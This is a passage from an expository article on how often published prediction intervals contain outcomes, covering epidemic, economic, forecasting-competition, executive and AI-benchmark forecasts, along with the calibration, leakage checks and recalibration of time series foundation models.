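The shortfall still does not decisively reject the model, because the predictive distributions are wide enough to be compatible with several years of 3% growth. Their standard deviation for a single year's growth is about 10 percentage points. A full check would simulate the six years from the 2019 fit, including the uncertainty in the parameters, and find the percentile of the actual outcome. It would also count the six years as one result, comparable with the earlier steps of about a decade. That result would be on the low side, like the four before it.

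The forecasts are too wide to be very useful. Actual growth has been slower and much steadier than the model implies, so a forecaster who predicted 3.5% with a margin of a few points would have done better in most of these years. If growth continues at 3% a year, the forecasts will move further from it, and by 2040 output would be high enough for the model to predict growth of about 10% a year.

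## How often do published prediction intervals contain the outcome?

Roodman's forecasts for the years since 2019 allowed for far more variation in growth than occurred. Published forecasts more often allow for too little variation. The largest body of evidence comes from epidemic forecasts, because the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and similar projects collected them from many teams in a common format before anyone knew the outcomes.

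### COVID-19 deaths

Each week, the Hub combined the teams' forecasts into an *ensemble*, here meaning a combination of different models rather than repeated runs of one. In *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S*, Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues checked 2,512 of its early forecasts against cumulative deaths reported between late May and late July 2020. The nominal 95% intervals contained 92% to 96% of outcomes, but only after rounding.

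| Weeks ahead | 95% intervals, as issued | 95% intervals, rounded | 50% intervals, as issued | 50% intervals, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 95.6% | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 93.2% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 93.8% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The ensemble averaged the ends of the teams' intervals, so the ends of its own intervals were rarely whole numbers. Suppose a territory has had 40 deaths and the interval for next week's total runs from 40.2 to 43.1. If there are no deaths that week, the total stays at 40 and the forecast counts as a miss. Rounding the interval outwards, to 40 and 44, makes it a hit. Rounding is reasonable because deaths are whole numbers, but 99 of the 120 forecasts whose result it changed were for weeks with no new deaths. The unrounded coverage of 87% to 90% is therefore probably a better guide for places with many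 deaths.

A longer study, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), gave a similar figure. It examined 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows five of the models, with coverage averaged over the 50 states and horizons of one to four weeks. The last column gives the weighted interval score relative to that of a baseline that predicts no change, so lower is better.

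| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| No-change baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

None of the 28 models reached 95% coverage, and the median was 79%. The baseline was almost as well calibrated as the ensemble, but its score was much worse. The ensemble's 50% intervals contained slightly too many outcomes and its 95% intervals contained too few, which suggests that the tails of its predictive distributions were too light. DeepGLEAM had the same problem, but more severely.

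For most models, coverage changed little between one and four weeks ahead. Four-week forecasts scored about 76% worse than one-week forecasts, but the intervals widened to match the loss of accuracy.

Coverage varied more between waves of the epidemic. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at states where deaths were changing fast. The models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% but were very wide. Cramer and colleagues warn that selecting waves after the event raises the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

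### COVID-19 cases

Case forecasts had much worse coverage than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9,700,728 forecasts from 24 teams, made between July 2020 and December 2021 for the nation, states and counties. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and only one team's contained at least 90% at all geographic scales. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any scale. Unlike for deaths, coverage was clearly worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

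The intervals failed mostly when cases were rising. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's forecasts for the following week had coverage below 50%. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing case forecasts after a final set of ensemble forecasts in December 2021. In that set, most locations' case counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

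LNQ-ens1, the team with the best coverage, stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record leaves out two of the three hardest periods.

Lopez and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of forecasting cases to the order of events. People test positive before they die, so forecasters can use a rise in cases to predict a rise in deaths. Of the 28 models in the study of deaths, 24 used case counts as an input. Teams forecasting cases had no comparable signal. Internet searches and medical claims improved case forecasts only modestly, and studies of wastewater data gave mixed results.

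States revised their counts and changed their definitions of a case, but removing the weeks with revised or unusual counts hardly changed the results. Poor data could still be part of the explanation if who got tested changed gradually, for example as home tests spread.

The two studies also cover different periods. The study of deaths ended in October 2021, so it missed the Omicron wave, during which the case forecasts were at their worst. This difference can explain only part of the gap, since case coverage had already collapsed in November 2020.

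*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also found that prediction intervals were too narrow overall. It covered thirteen teams' forecasts from October to December 2020 and followed an evaluation plan deposited before the first forecast. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons.

Prediction intervals can also be too narrow for a familiar virus such as influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals for US hospital admissions fell from 90% one week ahead to 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and from 86% to 78% in the second. Almost all the individual models were overconfident too. Forecasters had little comparable past data for admissions, which may have made the intervals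 harder to calibrate.

### Projections that assume a scenario

Beyond a few weeks, the course of an epidemic depends on vaccines, behaviour and new variants. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub therefore asked teams to project what would happen under stated assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake. In *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues evaluated 14 rounds of these projections, published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round covered four scenarios, with projections 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

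A miss can mean that the model was wrong or that the assumptions did not come true. To isolate misses caused by the model, Howerton and colleagues first discarded the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and variant characteristics, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

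| Outcome | Ensemble: coverage of 95% intervals | Median single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The ensemble's intervals missed the outcome about four times as often as stated, so the study's description of their coverage as near the target is generous. The figures also describe projections whose assumptions turned out roughly right. A health official reading the projections at the time had four scenarios to choose from and could not know which would come closest, or when the next variant would arrive. Unforeseen variants appeared after 22 weeks on average.

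### Why combining models helped

The ensemble had about twice the coverage of a typical single model in the scenario projections, and it was among the best in both US studies of short-term forecasts. Combining models can improve coverage because errors in the centres of their forecasts partly cancel when the models disagree, and because the disagreement can widen the combined distribution.

How much each mechanism contributes depends on how the analyst combines the models. The early death ensemble averaged quantiles, so its 0.9 quantile was the average of the teams' 0.9 quantiles. The scenario ensemble averaged probabilities, after discarding the highest and lowest values. Suppose two models' forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and +1. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred at 0 with the same standard deviation, and its 95%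 interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96, whereas averaging their probabilities widens the interval to between −2.65 and 2.65.

The better method depends on why the models disagree. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in two cases.

| True distribution | Each model alone | Average of quantiles | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the models | 83% | 95% | 99% |
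| One of the two models, each equally likely | 72% | 83% | 95% |

Averaging quantiles is right if both models are imperfect estimates of the same distribution, while averaging probabilities is right if they are rival hypotheses and one of them is correct. Howerton and colleagues judged that their models were closer to rival hypotheses, and averaging probabilities did better in their data. In both rows, either kind of average has better coverage than a single model.

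Combining models cannot correct an error they all share. When no team foresaw how fast Omicron would spread, the ensemble missed too. Lopez and colleagues found that during such periods the ensemble often predicted that cases would rise or fall, but underestimated how fast.

### Economic forecasts

Economists have usually tested whole predictive distributions instead of reporting coverage, and some of the forecasts they tested were too wide. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters have given probabilities for different inflation rates since 1968. Diebold, Tay and Wallis (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation*, found that these forecasts generally overstated the chance that inflation would fall far below expectations. In the later years, they overstated the chance of a large surprise in either direction. Errors also tended to persist from one year to the next,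 although the forecasters eventually adapted. The study had fewer than thirty outcomes, one for each year since 1968.

Statistical models of the US economy failed more often. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, used data from 1959 to 2010. Most of their models predicted growth or inflation from its own past and one other series, such as an interest rate or the money supply, and produced normal forecast distributions. The table shows how many of these 32 models were rejected at the 5% level by two tests of the PIT values for forecasts one quarter ahead. The Anderson–Darling test resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but gives more weight to the tails.

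| Forecast | Rejected by Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Rejected by Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 of 32 | 18 of 32 |
| Inflation | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone would have detected almost none of the problems. But a few unusual quarters could have caused all 32 rejections, because the 32 models predicted the same inflation figures and used the same past inflation. The rejections should therefore not be counted as 32 separate failures.

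Combining models helped here as well. A simple average of the predictive distributions passed both tests for output growth, and an average that gave more weight to the models best supported by past data passed both for inflation. At the one-year horizon, the Anderson–Darling test rejected only 2 of the 32 growth models and 7 of the 32 inflation models. These low counts are weak evidence of better calibration, because Rossi and Sekhposyan had to split the forecasts into four non-overlapping groups, each with less data.

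The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts since the 1990s as *fan charts*, whose shaded bands widen with the forecast horizon. In the first evaluation of these charts, Wallis (2001) found that the forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated but those for a year ahead were less so, because the bands widened too quickly.

Evaluations of this kind usually test each horizon separately. *Are Central Banks' Fancharts Reliable?* objects that this ignores how errors at different horizons are related, since a shock that raises inflation next quarter will probably still affect it a year later. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, applied three versions of a test that covers all horizons jointly. The inflation charts passed all three, but the GDP growth charts passed only the version that gives the most weight to short horizons.

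The inflation result may seem surprising because, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts made in mid-2021. Higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain about half of that error. But, as with the inflation models discussed earlier, a temporary failure can average out over a long record, especially if the test allows for persistent errors and so treats the episode as little more than one bad outcome. The Bank's forecasts also assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, so, like the epidemic scenarios, they can miss because an assumption failed.

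### Forecasting competitions

In the M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, entrants forecast thousands of business, economic and other series whose final values the organisers have withheld. The third competition, M3, had 3,003 series. In 2002, Rob Hyndman and three colleagues studied automatic exponential smoothing using data from M3 and the original competition. Their study is the source of the figures mentioned earlier, that nominal 95% intervals contained the outcome 71% to 87% of the time.

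Entrants in the 2018 M4 forecasting competition were asked for point forecasts and 95% intervals for 100,000 series. Most methods' intervals were too narrow, but the two methods with the most accurate point forecasts had coverage within about one percentage point of 95%. One combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the other averaged standard methods using weights learned from a large set of series. Both could learn how large forecast errors tend to be from thousands of other series, whereas a model fitted to one short series has only a few dozen values from which to estimate this.

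### Chief financial officers

People who state intervals from judgment have done worse than most of these models. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey spent ten years asking chief financial officers of US companies to forecast the S&P 500 share index's return over the following year. Each officer gave an 80% interval, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low figure and a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed the high one. Of more than 13,300 intervals, only 36% contained the actual return.

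The officers widened their intervals when markets were volatile, but not by enough, and their coverage was worst at those times. Officers whose intervals for the share index were too narrow also tended to be overconfident about their own companies.

The responses provide less evidence than their number suggests. All the officers in a given quarterly survey were forecasting the return over the same one-year period, and the periods for successive surveys overlap by nine months. The data therefore contain about forty different outcomes but only about ten separate years. Even so, if the 80% intervals were correct, they would contain four or fewer of ten independent outcomes only 0.6% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the low coverage.

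### Forecasts of AI progress

Far fewer checks exist for interval forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest in which paid forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported the first results, for June 2022. Two of the four scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the central forecast was 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the central forecast was 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

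If the intervals were correct and the outcomes independent, two or more of the four outcomes would fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. But improvements in language models raised the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the outcomes were not independent, and the contest is weaker evidence than the 5% figure suggests.

A later check of three-year forecasts found errors in the same direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, about AI benchmarks in 2025. The institute later found that the superforecasters had given less than a 10% chance to scores as high as those reached on MATH and MMLU, while the specialists had given more than 20%. An outcome with a 7% or 9% chance of being exceeded still lies inside a central 90% interval, so these errors were not extreme. They also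 come from the same period of AI progress as the misses in 2022, so they add less evidence than a new set of outcomes would.

### What the fields have in common

Coverage figures for 80% and 95% intervals are hard to compare directly. One way to compare them is to estimate each interval's width as a fraction of the correct width, assuming normal errors and correctly centred forecasts. For example, a nominal 95% interval that contains 79% of outcomes extends 1.25 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, so it is 64% as wide as it should be.

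| Forecasts | Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage | Implied share of correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, ensemble | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| Exponential smoothing, competition data | 95% | 71% to 87% | 54% to 77% |
| COVID-19 scenarios, ensemble (cases) | 95% | 79% | 64% |
| Influenza admissions 2022–23, ensemble, four weeks ahead | 95% | 78% | 62% |
| Share returns, financial officers | 80% | 36% | 36% |
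| COVID-19 scenarios, median single model (cases) | 95% | 40% | 27% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because many misses came from forecasts centred in the wrong place. Case forecasts missed in one direction as a wave grew and in the other as it receded, so widening every interval by the same factor would not have corrected them.

In most fields, forecasters base their intervals partly on the size of past errors. Such intervals are too narrow when a process becomes more volatile and too wide when it becomes calmer. This would explain both the failures in epidemic waves and the overly wide intervals for inflation in the 1990s, a calm decade after the swings of the 1970s and early 1980s. The 2026 study of inflation found the same pattern in one model's US forecasts. It would not explain the financial officers' intervals, which were far narrower than the past variation in share returns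 would justify.

The fields differ most in how much warning forecasters get. Forecasters can use case counts to predict deaths, but they had no equally reliable early indicator for case counts themselves or for the jump in MATH scores.

They also differ in how much independent evidence supports each figure. About 97% of the 9.7 million case forecasts were for counties, but these predicted fewer than 250,000 weekly counts, an average of about forty forecasts per count. Cases in neighbouring counties usually rise and fall together. If the misses of any two counties in the same week had a correlation of just 0.1, one team's forecasts for all 3,143 counties that week would contain only about as much information on coverage as ten independent forecasts. Successive weeks belong to the same few waves, which further reduces the effective number of outcomes. By contrast, the M4 series come from many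 sources and end at different dates, so M4's coverage figures are much more precise as averages, but they cannot show how often a method's intervals will fail when one shock affects every series at once.

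## Are pretrained forecasting models calibrated, and does recalibration help?

The two most accurate methods in the M4 competition learned from many series at once how large forecast errors tend to be. *Time series foundation models* extend this approach. Developers train one large neural network on series from many fields, and users apply it to new series without refitting it, which researchers call *zero-shot* forecasting. The user supplies a series' recent values, and the model returns a predictive distribution for each of the next values. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to models that are trained on several domains or datasets and can forecast new series without retraining.

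*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the models by the form of their output.

| Output | What the model produces for each future date | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Parameters of a distribution, such as a Student's t or a mixture | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1 |
| Bins | A probability for each of many small ranges of values | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
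| Quantiles | Values at a fixed list of quantile levels | Chronos-Bolt, TiRex, TimesFM |
| Sampled paths | Simulated trajectories, from which the analyst computes quantiles | Sundial |

Many quantile models give only the nine deciles (0.1 to 0.9), so their widest central interval has a nominal coverage of 80%. Because the quantiles are separate for each date, they also can't be used for the checks on whole trajectories described earlier.

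### Average calibration

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong) with two baselines, ARIMA and N-BEATS. ARIMA is a family of classical models that predict a series from its own past values and shocks. N-BEATS is a neural network, which they trained separately on each dataset. The forecasts covered the next 64 time steps.

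The measure of calibration is the absolute difference between each decile's nominal level and the share of outcomes at or below it, averaged over the nine deciles. Perfect calibration gives zero, and forecasts that are always too high or always too low give 50 percentage points.

| Data | Five foundation models (points) | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
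| Shop sales, daily | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose levels, every five minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Reported crimes, daily | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patents, monthly | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Simulated independent noise | 0.4 to 1.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

The foundation models were better calibrated than both baselines on every dataset except patents, where YingLong did worse than either.

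The ARIMA results probably exaggerate this advantage. ARIMA includes the correct model for independent normal noise, yet its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, which by itself would produce an error of about 11 points. This suggests a fault in how the intervals were computed rather than a limit of the method, so N-BEATS is the more useful comparison.

Adler and colleagues also found no general tendency for intervals to be too narrow or too wide. All five models' intervals were too narrow on the patents data, but with that data excluded, average coverage ranged from 6 points too high to about 10 points too low. Neural networks that classify images or answer questions are often overconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest that forecasting models differ because their training minimises a loss that is lowest, on average, when the predicted quantiles are correct.

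Overconfidence did appear in forecasts of 256 steps. Some models forecast a block of steps, add their own forecasts to the input as if they were observations, and forecast the next block. In a random walk with shock variance v, a model that appends its median forecasts for the first 64 steps gives the 65th step a variance of v instead of 65v. Its 80% interval for that step contains the outcome only 13% of the time. The model can carry the uncertainty forward by appending a randomly drawn path instead and repeating this many times. Adler and colleagues found that this reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need to reuse their own forecasts, tended to be better calibrated.

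### Errors that average out

The 2026 study tested 14 models on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency, and reached a less favourable conclusion. It used four error measures, each averaged over the nine deciles:

- The *pooled error* is the difference between the nominal and observed shares, with all horizons combined.
- The *horizon-wise error* is the same difference calculated separately for each horizon, then averaged over the horizons.
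- The *conditional error* compares the shares among forecasts for the same horizon with similar predicted quantiles, then averages over all forecasts and horizons. It is zero if the forecasts have quantile calibration at those levels.
- The *worst-horizon conditional error* is the conditional error at the horizon where it is largest.

Each measure is at least as large as the one before it. Suppose that 97% of outcomes fall below the 0.9 quantile one day ahead, but only 83% do two days ahead. Combining equal numbers of both gives 90%, so the pooled error is zero, but the horizon-wise error is 7 points. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so pooling can only reduce the measured error or leave it unchanged. The same reasoning applies to pooling forecasts with high and low predicted quantiles at a single horizon.

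The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for six of the models.

| Model | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Conditional | Worst-horizon conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 19.1 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 21.6 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 26.3 |

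Some of the increase from left to right is due to chance, because smaller groups of forecasts give noisier shares. Correcting for this removes roughly half to three quarters of the increase from horizon-wise to conditional error, depending on the model. But chance does not explain all of it. The increase from pooled to horizon-wise error was statistically significant in 82% of model-dataset pairs where the dataset had at least two series, and the increase to conditional error was significant in 65%. About 5% would be expected by chance.

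Pooling can hide very large errors. For Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the pooled coverage error was only 0.8 points, but coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and the error reached 38 points at some horizons. These larger errors would have affected anyone who needed a forecast for a particular hour.

The same model also forecast hourly air pollution. Outcomes fell below its predicted 0.1 quantile 26% of the time when that prediction was in the highest fifth and 2% of the time when it was in the lowest fifth, so high predictions were too high and low ones too low. This pattern recurred across several models and datasets.

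Sundial had a simpler fault. Its intervals were much too narrow, and those with a nominal coverage of 80% contained only 40% of outcomes.

### How far do the two studies disagree?

The 2025 and 2026 studies agree closely where they measured the same thing. Both tested the same versions of Chronos-Bolt and TiRex. The two models' errors average 5.8 and 5.6 points over the six real datasets in the 2025 study, and their pooled errors are 5.1 and 5.0 points in the 2026 study. The 2025 study called the models well calibrated because errors of this size are small compared with the baselines'. The 2026 study did not test any classical baselines, so it does not contradict that comparison.

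The disagreement is about what the average error shows. Adler and colleagues did not calculate errors conditional on the predicted value, but they did check calibration at longer horizons and found errors near or below 5 points even at 64 steps for reviews, sales and crimes. In the larger study, this result doesn't hold for many other datasets. Good average calibration also isn't common to all foundation models, since Sundial and Chronos-T5, which the first study left out, lack it.

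### Were the test series really withheld?

A foundation model may have been trained on the series used to test it. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) checked how the papers on 22 such models used 401 datasets. Only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that also served as a supposedly unseen test for Chronos and TimesFM.

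Checking for overlap is hard because datasets get new names and formats as they pass between collections. The same electricity data appear as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Another dataset is a copy of the Australian series with every value divided by 1,000.

Information can also leak through a different series from the same period. If a model's training data include the German DAX share index through early 2020, they contain the shape of the COVID-19 crash. Its forecast of the US S&P 500 for those months is therefore not a fair test, even if the training data include no S&P 500 values. Splitting the data by date prevents this leakage only if the same cutoff applies to every series in the training collection.

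Leakage could affect both calibration studies. Adler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, none of the models had trained on the test datasets except Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, which had trained on the sales data. Those two had the largest errors of the five models on that dataset, so any leakage gave them no visible advantage. In the 2026 study, "zero-shot" means only that nobody fine-tuned the models on the test datasets. Its data came from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark whose solar-power series cover Alabama, and Meyer and colleagues found that Chronos's training data included solar power from every US state. Leakage would usually make a model look better calibrated than it is, so it casts more doubt on Adler and colleagues' favourable conclusion than on the 2026 study's unfavourable one.

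Researchers have several ways to guard against leakage:

- **Separate training data.** GIFT-Eval supplies about 230 billion data points for training and keeps its test data apart. This protects the test only if developers use that collection and nothing that overlaps with the test.
- **Later data.** *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing a model only on dates after its knowledge cutoff, and updating the benchmark as new models appear.
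- **Live forecasts.** The M6 competition asked for forecasts of financial assets before the outcomes existed.
- **Audits.** Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, briefly fine-tune a model on a dataset. If the loss falls unusually fast while the model's parameters barely change, the model may have trained on that dataset before.

When test data postdate a model's training data, the model cannot have seen the outcomes, but it may have trained on similar series. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that the model can still benefit from this familiarity with the field. This is no problem for a user in the same field, but the results may not hold in other fields.

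### Recalibration on withheld data

An analyst can correct a model's quantiles without retraining it. Suppose that on withheld data only 80% of outcomes fall below the model's 0.9 quantile, while 90% fall below its 0.96 quantile. The analyst then uses the 0.96 quantile wherever a 0.9 quantile is needed. *Isotonic recalibration* does this for all levels by fitting a non-decreasing curve from nominal level to observed share. Where the observed share falls as the nominal level rises, the fit replaces the neighbouring shares with their average.

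*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested recalibration on 588 model-dataset pairs. For most datasets, it fitted the curve to the earliest 20% of each series' forecasts and tested it on the rest. Recalibration reduced the horizon-wise error in 62% of the pairs. On average, it reduced the pooled error by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the conditional error by 15%.

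Recalibration worked best when a model had the same fault everywhere. It reduced the pooled error by more than half for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. Recalibration also raised the coverage of nominal 90% intervals from 77% to 91% for Chronos-2's forecasts of daily traffic speeds in Seattle.

A single recalibration curve cannot correct errors in opposite directions. In the earlier example, 97% of outcomes fell below the 0.9 quantile at one horizon and 83% at the other. Using a higher quantile would reduce the error at the second horizon but increase it at the first, and using a lower one would do the reverse. The study proves that no such curve can bring the horizon-wise error below half of the original gap between the horizon-wise and pooled errors. In the example, that limit is 3.5 points. For the hourly Seattle forecasts,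 recalibration raised the horizon-wise error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. The air-pollution forecasts remained too extreme at both ends because the curve made the same change to high and low predictions.

When the study chose the calibration data at random instead of from the earliest period, the pooled error fell by 67% and the horizon-wise error fell in 80% of pairs. Random splits give forecasting models the same false advantage.

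Isotonic recalibration can make extreme quantiles less calibrated. A curve fitted only to the deciles is flat beyond them, so it gives the 0.01 quantile the same corrected level as the 0.1 quantile. In a test on four models, this increased the average error at the 0.01 level from 7.7 to 10.3 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, reduced the original error to 3.9 points.

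### Adaptive conformal inference

An analyst can update a correction after every outcome instead of fitting it once. *Conformal* methods use the sizes of past errors to set the width of new intervals. Their original coverage guarantee requires the observations to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, which is rarely true of a time series. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candes, 2021) removed this requirement with a simple feedback rule that works with any forecasting model.

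Let α be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and let a be a working miss rate that may differ from it. At each step, the analyst issues an interval with nominal coverage 1 − a, observes the outcome, and updates a:

new a = a + g(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if not, and g is a small positive number. With g = 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

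To see why this forces the right coverage, add up the updates over T forecasts containing M misses. The total change in a is g(Tα − M), so

M/T − α = (first a − last a)/(gT).

The working rate a stays between −g and 1 + g. If a falls below 0, the analyst issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so a rises. If a exceeds 1, the analyst issues an empty interval, which always misses, so a falls. Because a is bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. If a starts at 0.1 and g is 0.005, the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.2 points after 10,000.

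This derivation requires no assumptions about the data or the quality of the model. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the original one because it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream of data.

### Why forced coverage is not evidence about the model

A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage over every ten forecasts, whatever the outcomes, by issuing nine infinite intervals and then an empty one, even though none of these intervals contains any information. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses this "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline to check coverage measures. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gave an earlier version that alternates between the largest allowed interval and one of zero width.

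If the forecaster chooses the empty intervals at random, the misses are also independent, so the forecasts would pass both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests. A test that accounts for interval width would reject them, because the infinite intervals always contain the outcome and the empty ones never do. The interval score would also reveal the problem, because it is infinite.

Any model will reach correct coverage if an analyst applies the feedback rule for long enough, so reaching it is not evidence for the model. The analyst can still learn about the model from its coverage before the adjustment, or from the working rate a. If a settles near 0.02 when the target is 0.1, the model's nominal 98% intervals contain only about 90% of outcomes.

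### Coverage over shorter periods

A user may care more about coverage this season than over several years. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) tested three foundation models on four daily series, using nominal 80% intervals up to 16 days ahead. They calculated coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and defined *local error* as its root-mean-square difference from 80%. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an average local error of about 4 percentage points if misses were independent, and overlapping forecasts would raise it.

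The paper compares the models' own intervals with those from four conformal methods and from a new method it introduces. The new method divides each past error by the model's predicted spread, fits a GARCH model to these scaled errors, and uses it to widen or narrow the next interval. The table gives results for TimesFM forecasts one to four days ahead.

| Series | Coverage: unadjusted | Coverage: adaptive conformal | Coverage: GARCH correction | Local error: unadjusted | Local error: adaptive conformal | Local error: GARCH correction |
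|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, Washington | 78.2% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 7.3 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Colorado River flow | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 9.4 | 19.2 | 6.2 |
| Electricity demand, New York | 72.1% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 10.3 | 16.1 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, Pasadena | 75.9% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 8.9 | 16.0 | 6.3 |

For electricity demand, adaptive conformal inference brought average coverage almost to 80% but increased the local error by more than half. Its intervals were also about 26% wider than those from the GARCH correction, which had almost the same average coverage. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, series and range of horizons, the unadjusted intervals had a lower local error than any of the four conformal methods.

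One reason is that the rule adjusts slowly. With a target miss rate of 20% and g = 0.005, a period in which 40% of outcomes miss lowers the working rate by only 0.001 per forecast on average. At that pace, the rate would take 100 forecasts to fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the volatile period may be over by then. The rule also adjusts by the same amount for a narrow miss as for a large one, whereas a GARCH model responds to the size of the error. Cho and Matteson tried other values of g, but none consistently brought the local error close to that of their own method.

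The GARCH correction depends on an assumed pattern of volatility, and it adds less at longer horizons because its volatility forecasts return quickly to the long-run average. At those horizons, adaptive conformal inference became competitive for 95% intervals on the Colorado River.
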